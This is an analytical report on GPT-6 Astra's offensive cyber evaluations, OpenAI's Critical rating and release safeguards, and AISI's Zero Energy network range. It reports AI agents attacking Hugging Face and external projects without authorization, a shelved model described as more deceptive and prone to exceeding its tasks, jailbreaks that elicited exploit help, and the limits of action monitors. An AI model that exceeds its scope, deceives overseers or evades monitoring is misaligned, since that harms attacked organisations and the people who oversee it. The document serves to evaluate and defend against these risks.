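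OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra's best success rate on it was 31.5%. Some of the drop is due to scoring, since ExploitBench pools five attempts and gives partial credit, while the newer figure includes only complete attacks. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, scored 5.5%. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a High rating and released it on 22 September with the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol.

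The most direct evidence came from two long tests on widely used software, a browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts set the goal and supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra had the source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it broke out of the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary account to full control in less than 12 hours. In a similar search in the spring, GPT-5.5 had worked for days without producing a complete attack.

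Irregular also tested Astra, this time without public internet access. In its FrontierCyber suite, the model has to break into current software and hardware with no planted flaws. CyScenarioBench tests whether it can carry out a long attack from start to finish. The table combines figures from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and OpenAI's system card.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
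| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The improvement is large, but the difficulty labels are unreliable. Irregular assigned them by predicting how hard each challenge would be, and both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The failure on Elite challenges is also weak evidence of a limit on capability, because there were only seven. A model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

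Astra improved much less at evasion, which in cybersecurity usually means avoiding detection. It succeeded on 52% of Irregular's short evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company with good monitoring may therefore have a better chance of catching Astra than the other scores suggest.

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding, since both conditions for Critical involve hardened systems. But Irregular ran its browser challenge with the sandbox switched off, so Astra's success there was not a complete break-in, while OpenAI's browser test required the model to escape the sandbox. The two companies may also have meant different things by "hardened".

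The framework requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes only two complete successes in its own tests, so its rating involved some judgement, which the framework allows. If OpenAI was wrong to rate Astra Critical, the main harm was delay and inconvenience to users, whereas a mistaken High rating might have led it to release a dangerous model with weaker protections.

Cyber ranges played little part in the published case. CyScenarioBench comes closest, and the system card gives no results from AISI's ranges.

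### Two ways for Astra to cause harm

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, distinguishes two risk pathways. In the first, a malicious user gets Astra to develop new exploits or attack a well-defended target. OpenAI's worst cases include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software and a major intrusion into the international financial system. In the second, Astra attacks something without authorization, as agents running on other OpenAI models did in July. The second pathway can happen before release because it doesn't require a customer.

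Most of the protections work mainly against one pathway.

| Protection | Against malicious users | Against unauthorized action by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Little effect after release | Keeps agents in training and testing away from the internet and other internal networks |
| Encryption of saved versions | Makes a stolen copy harder to use | Could also hinder an agent that tried to copy the model |
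| Training | Teaches Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests | Teaches Astra to respect limits on its task |
| Monitoring | Checks conversations for misuse and blocks risky answers | Checks Astra's reasoning and actions, and can stop its work |
| Restricted access | Withholds advanced cyber help from the general public | Little effect, since a trusted user's agent can still exceed its scope |
| User vetting | Checks who is asking for that help | Little effect, for the same reason |

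During development, OpenAI relied mainly on isolation and monitoring. From 7 August it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. It also required each Astra model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it as a coding agent, and at first it limited access even to models that had passed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

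One of OpenAI's capability tests shows why the company needed several layers of isolation. OpenAI had Astra attack 22 programs of the kinds it uses in its own systems, including three that control outgoing network traffic. Astra broke into ten, including one of those three, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one of the 22. In July, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through a flaw in a single shared program. OpenAI says its security does not depend on any of the 22 programs alone, because other barriers surround them.

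After release, the restrictions on cyber work strongly affect what a user can get from Astra. In OpenAI's tests on tasks that involved proving a flaw could be exploited, Astra completed 2.4% with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders. OpenAI opened advanced cyber work to a small group of testers first and planned to expand Daybreak Blue afterwards.

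Vetting therefore becomes more important as the programme grows. Someone who takes over a vetted account could get much of the help that OpenAI withholds from the public, and outsiders had reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. OpenAI lists compromised accounts as a threat and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. These users still face limits, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the tasks in a test of more advanced cyber requests.

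### Who tested the protections

OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with prompts designed to get around those of earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the choice of prompts gave Astra an advantage in this comparison. The test left out the classifiers and monitors that a real attacker would also have to get past, so it does not measure the whole system.

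OpenAI also ran automated searches for jailbreaks against the model and its safeguards together. The search programs had access to Astra's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which ordinary attackers don't have. The searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI put fixes in place and was still testing them against new variations when it published the system card.

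Four private companies or groups, which OpenAI does not name, then looked for jailbreaks using more information than an ordinary user would have. None found a jailbreak that unlocked prohibited cyber help and left Astra capable enough for that help to be useful. This is encouraging, but the system card does not give the number of hours they spent, so it is hard to tell how much effort a real attacker would need. AISI's experts needed six hours to break GPT-5.5's safeguards. The card describes AISI's tests of Astra's behaviour and reasoning, but no attempt by AISI to break the model's safeguards against misuse.

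The protections against unauthorized action received more outside testing, but the results were less reassuring. In OpenAI's tests, Astra stayed within its scope more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found that it sometimes attacked external software projects in simulations. OpenAI knew of AISI's early results when it released the model, and it published them in the system card. AISI's higher figure came out more than three weeks later.

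AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers for its test, so the rates it measured don't apply directly to the public product. OpenAI also tested its safeguards against the events of July. It believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents ran without them. This supports releasing a model with safeguards, though a test based on a known attack is easier to pass than one based on an unfamiliar one.

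The new monitor for unauthorized actions works alongside the agent instead of approving each action in advance, so an agent can do harm before the monitor stops it. The monitor does not cover one of OpenAI's APIs, and for some requests through another, it can send an alert but cannot pause the agent automatically. OpenAI also conceded in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

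OpenAI published less evidence about isolation, encryption and vetting. It says it continuously tests its network boundaries with automated attacks, but the system card does not report how often those attacks succeed. Publishing such details might help an attacker, but without them outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for some of the protections that matter most if someone tries to steal the model.

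### Can safeguards make a Critical model safe to release?

OpenAI's argument starts from the difference between what a model can do without safeguards and what people can do with the public product. For malicious users, the reasoning can be written roughly as

expected harm = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × chance that the attack then works × damage per attack.

A more capable model makes an attack more likely to succeed and may increase the damage. But expected harm can stay the same or fall if the safeguards improve enough.

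According to the published figures, Astra solved about 2.5 times as many FrontierCyber challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of jailbreak prompts that got past the model's refusals fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. If those were the only changes, expected harm might fall by about half.

The calculation leaves out too much to justify the release. The jailbreak prompts favoured Astra, and refusals are only one layer of the safeguards. More importantly, Astra can apparently complete some attacks that earlier models could not, and these might do far more damage than the attacks that became easier. OpenAI describes a Critical capability as one that could open "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". No one has a reliable estimate of how much damage such an attack would do, so OpenAI had to rely on judgement.

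Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already objected that it was very unclear what level of assurance would be enough, even for High models. Astra's system card gives numerical thresholds for several biological tests, but it still gives no refusal rate or alignment score that would have stopped the release on cyber grounds.

In another dispute over loose wording, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its High rating required, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI, which had both written the rule and decided whether it had complied, replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

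After the Hugging Face breach, critics asked whether OpenAI had already crossed the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the unreleased model involved in the attack seemed to meet the definition of Critical. He asked whether OpenAI would put Critical safeguards in place before going further. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, also thought a plain reading of the framework suggested a Critical rating. OpenAI stopped using that model in July and later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so it evidently never gave the earlier one that rating.

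Calvin's question also applies to Astra, because the framework calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules. On 28 August, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating, it restarted a large training run that it had held back since the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI can reasonably reply that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out Critical, and that it had set stricter controls before work continued. It told Axios for *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. A stricter reader would answer that OpenAI listed new controls without setting a standard for how good they had to be. OpenAI accepted part of this criticism on 18 August, when it said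 it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

The release follows a sound principle that a model shouldn't be banned for what it can do without safeguards if the safeguards reliably prevent it. The argument depends on that reliability, but OpenAI set the standard, ran much of the testing and judged the results itself, all within four weeks of its first warning. Holding back the advanced cyber features reduced the risk while OpenAI learned more, which makes the initial release easier to defend than a later expansion would be without better evidence.

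### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of monitoring

In September, OpenAI shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to a Reuters report of 28 September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

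The two decisions are consistent with OpenAI's argument. OpenAI released Astra despite its capability because it believed that the model's alignment and the other protections made up for it. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on alignment, which user vetting can't fix because an honest customer's agent may still exceed its permission. OpenAI could have relied more on monitoring, but it had written in Astra's system card that there was "no substitute" for a well-aligned model.

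OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is also evidence that its alignment tests can stop a release, even a commercially important one. Outsiders can't tell how close GPT-6 Astra came to failing. It had attacked outside targets in 12% of AISI's early simulations, and OpenAI still judged it fit for release. Without a published pass mark, outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse or whether OpenAI had become stricter.

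## Zero Energy: a hardened simulated network

When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September 2026, its most direct evidence was what the model could do to individual programs, such as a browser. There was much less public evidence of how it would perform against a whole company network with serious defences. AISI published some on 1 December, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's public release. It reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a range called Zero Energy in every run they completed. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the range as AISI's hardest to date.

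### A network built to keep intruders out

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI built it with SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government agency that advises organisations on defending their systems, helped review the design. The work took five months, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

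The network has separate corporate, management and research domains. A domain is a group of Windows machines and accounts under the same administrators. An intruder who takes over the corporate domain should therefore not automatically control the research domain. The battery company's barrier between its office and research networks has a similar purpose, but the same two administrators could still manage accounts on both sides.

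Employees use single sign-on, in which one login service gives them access to many systems. The company can enforce strict checks in one place and shut out a former employee everywhere at once, but the login service also becomes a valuable target. Administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated workstation, because if they also read email there, one malicious attachment could expose their credentials.

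Machines on the network sign or encrypt the traffic between them. Signatures let the receiving machine detect forged or altered messages, and encryption stops an intruder from reading the traffic. Security software on each machine, called endpoint protection, looks for malicious programs and blocks them.

AISI planted no path in Zero Energy for an agent to follow, whereas in The Last Ones it had arranged common weaknesses into one. The aim was to test whether a model can find and exploit a path on its own, according to the abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

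Each agent started on a machine that could connect to the network but had no credentials for any of the domains. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the administrator's password. AISI gave the agents this objective and no other guidance.

### Every completed run by two models, none by a third

The table combines the results reported by Zorz and Constantin with Wilson intervals calculated as before.

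| Model | Successful runs | 95% interval | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76–100% | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 74–100% | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Counting that run as a failure would lower the interval to about 65–99%, which hardly changes the overall result.

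GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. If it were as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, even if Sol had made only two attempts. The gap is striking because Sol had finished The Last Ones in seven of ten runs in July.

It would be hard to tell from Sol's failures alone whether the agent was too weak or the task was impossible, because the range has no planted path. The Astra models' successes show that there was a way in. However, AISI can't score such a range against a fixed list of steps, so these results don't show whether Sol nearly succeeded or got stuck at the start.

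AISI says in general terms that the successful agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and considers it a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving.

Some of the novelty may come from the range, since an agent that can get in with a reused password doesn't need to invent anything. Earlier models might have had some of this ability without needing to use it. But Sol needed it on Zero Energy and failed, so the Astra models probably did improve.

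GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI allowed Mythos Preview in April on The Last Ones, a much weaker range. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

GPT-6 Astra's median run took nearly three times as long as its successor's and cost about two and a half times as much. These ratios are rough because each model had only 11 or 12 runs. Both models succeeded every time, so speed and cost are the best available basis for comparing them, and the only measures on which a stronger model could do better.

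AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on the day of publication, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### A head start from a configuration error

AISI designed the range so that agents would have to take over the company's outward-facing machines before they could reach anything inside. A configuration error in the range's router let them reach protected internal systems without doing so. This made the network easier to attack, so the success rates may overstate what the models could do against the planned defences.

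The error probably doesn't explain most of the result, because Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed every time. An agent that could reach the internal systems had no credentials for them and still had to gain control of the research domain.

AISI's earlier ranges gave agents initial access, so their scores didn't measure whether agents could get in from outside. Zero Energy could have tested at least part of that, but the error let agents skip the outward-facing machines, so the results provide little evidence about whether agents could have broken into them.

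The mistake may also make the range more realistic in one respect. Although a specialist company and a government agency helped AISI, the network still contained an unintended error. Ordinary companies make configuration errors too, usually with fewer people checking. The result is therefore better evidence about a carefully built network with a mistake in it than about a perfectly configured one.

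### No security team

Zero Energy had automatic endpoint protection, but no people or AI systems to investigate alerts and shut an intruder out. This also makes the attack easier, and it may matter more than the router error because the agents needed hours or days, which would have given defenders time to respond. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI defenders greatly reduced AI attackers' success.

How much a security team would help depends on when it is working. If an agent running on GPT-6.2 Astra started at 6 p.m., the median run would finish at about 9:25 the next morning and the fastest before midnight. GPT-6 Astra's median run would span at least one working day if it started midweek, but if it started on a Friday evening, it would finish by Sunday lunchtime. A security team that checks alerts only in office hours might therefore be of little help. The attack on Hugging Face, much of which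 took place over a weekend, suggests the same.

Agents that had to avoid a security team would probably be slower, since they would have to give up noisy methods and wait between actions. They might also fail more often. In Irregular's tests, Astra was far better than Sol at breaking in but hardly better at short evasion tasks. A version of Zero Energy with active defenders could therefore give a much less one-sided result.

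### Missing protections and missing complications

AISI turned off a Windows protection that isolates sensitive information, including some credentials, from the rest of the machine, because it worked badly in a range where virtual machines ran inside other virtual machines. The protection makes it harder for an intruder who controls one computer to steal credentials from it and use them elsewhere. Turning it off may have helped the agents, but measuring how much would require rerunning the test with it on.

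The machines also had only the security updates available before September 2026, so they were at least two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that installs updates promptly would have fixed some of the flaws that remained in Zero Energy.

The network's size and simplicity have less predictable effects. A small network gives an agent fewer machines to search and fewer dead ends. But Zero Energy lacked the old systems and forgotten accounts that build up in a real company and often help attackers. It had no real users either, so an agent could not deceive employees or exploit their carelessness.

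All of the company's systems were on its own premises, which AISI concedes is unusual today. Most organisations use outside cloud companies to handle logins, as well as cloud-based security tools. Some of those services might stop an agent that succeeded in Zero Energy, while others would give it new systems to attack, so the result doesn't directly predict how an agent would perform against most organisations.

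The test's objective was also narrow. An attacker stealing research must find it and copy it out without being stopped, but the test required neither step. Administrative control would make both much easier, so the narrow objective probably inflates the apparent danger less than the lack of defenders does.

AISI notes that its choices may have understated the agents' abilities, since better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the results. With such help, Sol might have succeeded. The Astra models' success rate could not have been higher, but an attacker using them might have finished sooner or spent less. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who may be a more immediate threat than an agent working alone.

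All three models tested so far came from OpenAI, but AISI expects to test leading models from other companies. Another obvious change would be to correct the router. At the median costs, 12 more runs of each Astra model would cost about $7,200, a small sum for a range that took five months to build.

### What the public can get from the same model

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so its results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the public product. The public model's safeguards include refusing a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers high-risk.

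Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), one of the more sceptical outside readings, accepts that the test shows a big jump in capability. Its main reservation is that the test does not show that someone using the public version could break into a real company's network. It also notes that the simulated network had no security team and that the model had a head start.

This is a fair reading, and AISI makes the same point about safeguards. The objection applies to some conclusions people might draw from the test, not to the test itself. The results are most relevant to someone who has stolen the model or found a reliable jailbreak. They are also relevant to a developer running the model internally with reduced safeguards, as OpenAI was doing with other models when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

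AISI told the agents to attack, so Zero Energy provides no evidence about how often an agent would exceed its scope. The results do suggest that an Astra agent that did so could seriously damage even a well-defended company. Gaps in a test's isolation are therefore more dangerous when the agent is more capable.

### Evidence that arrives after release

OpenAI began giving access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 89 days before AISI published its results. The main public evidence that Astra could take over a hardened company network therefore came too late to influence the release decision.

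AISI had at least two reasons for the delay. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident in July and could resume most testing only around the end of September. The range also may not have existed in time. AISI says it built its harder ranges after its April report on Mythos Preview, and five months from mid-April is mid-September, nearly two weeks after Astra's release.

Running the test took much less time than building it. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model the following week, so AISI could have given OpenAI the results before the launch, even though the public didn't see them until December. Once a suitable range exists, a developer has little reason to release a new model before seeing the result.

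According to Constantin, AISI said the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models were Critical. OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch. Critical is the highest level, so no result from Zero Energy could have raised either model's rating.

The evidence fits one of the framework's two conditions for Critical particularly well: the ability to carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. AISI gave the agents only a goal, and they developed new techniques to reach it. Around the time of Astra's release, Irregular had found that the model solved 20 of Irregular's 22 short challenges at least once, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Zero Energy partly fills that gap. Someone who doubts the rating could still object that a network with a router error and a missing Windows protection is not fully hardened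 either.

The test confirmed the rating, but it did not establish that the release was safe. OpenAI's case for the release rested on Astra's safeguards, which AISI had switched off, so the test provides no evidence about whether they work. It does give a better idea of what an attacker would gain if they failed, which strengthens the case for demanding more evidence about them.

If OpenAI had rated Astra only High, the same result would have been much more damaging. OpenAI would have learned after three months that it had released the model with protections designed for a less dangerous one. It could then have restricted access, because Astra runs on computers that OpenAI controls, but it could not have undone any attacks that had already happened. Late evidence is much less useful for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot restrict access after release.

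Although the Zero Energy results came late, they are still a good reason for OpenAI to check vetted defenders' accounts more strictly before it gives more of those defenders access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities.

### Advice to organisations

The NCSC responded the day AISI published its results. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, warns that the progress of leading AI models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It told organisations to reassess their risk, expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

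Zero Energy gives organisations that already follow good practice a strong reason to reassess their risk, because the range followed much of that practice and the agents still got through. It is weaker evidence for the advice to expose fewer systems to the internet, since the router error let the agents avoid the outward-facing machines. That advice is still sensible, because an intruder can't attack a system from outside without a way to connect to it.

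Other tests give stronger support for installing updates within hours. An update can reveal the flaw it fixes, and an attacker can then exploit that flaw on any machine without the update. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview turned many known flaws into working attacks within two hours each, so an organisation that waits a month to install an update gives such an agent plenty of time. But updates can't fix a flaw that only the attacker knows about, so organisations also need to detect intruders and limit how far they can go.

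Most attacks in late 2026 were less sophisticated than those in Zero Energy. On 24 November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). None of the weaknesses were new. The attackers mostly combined existing hacking software with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. They were faster and more persistent, but the old defences still worked against them.

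The Last Ones is therefore a better guide than Zero Energy to the immediate danger for a company that has neglected those defences. Zero Energy matters more to organisations that already have basic defences and assumed they were enough. How long they have to prepare depends partly on when an open-weight model reaches Astra's level. If the gap were still four to seven months, as AISI had estimated for GLM-5.2, that would happen between January and April 2027, though a jump as large as Astra's may take longer to match. But an organisation that needs several months to separate its networks or replace old systems can't safely wait to see how long the gap will be.
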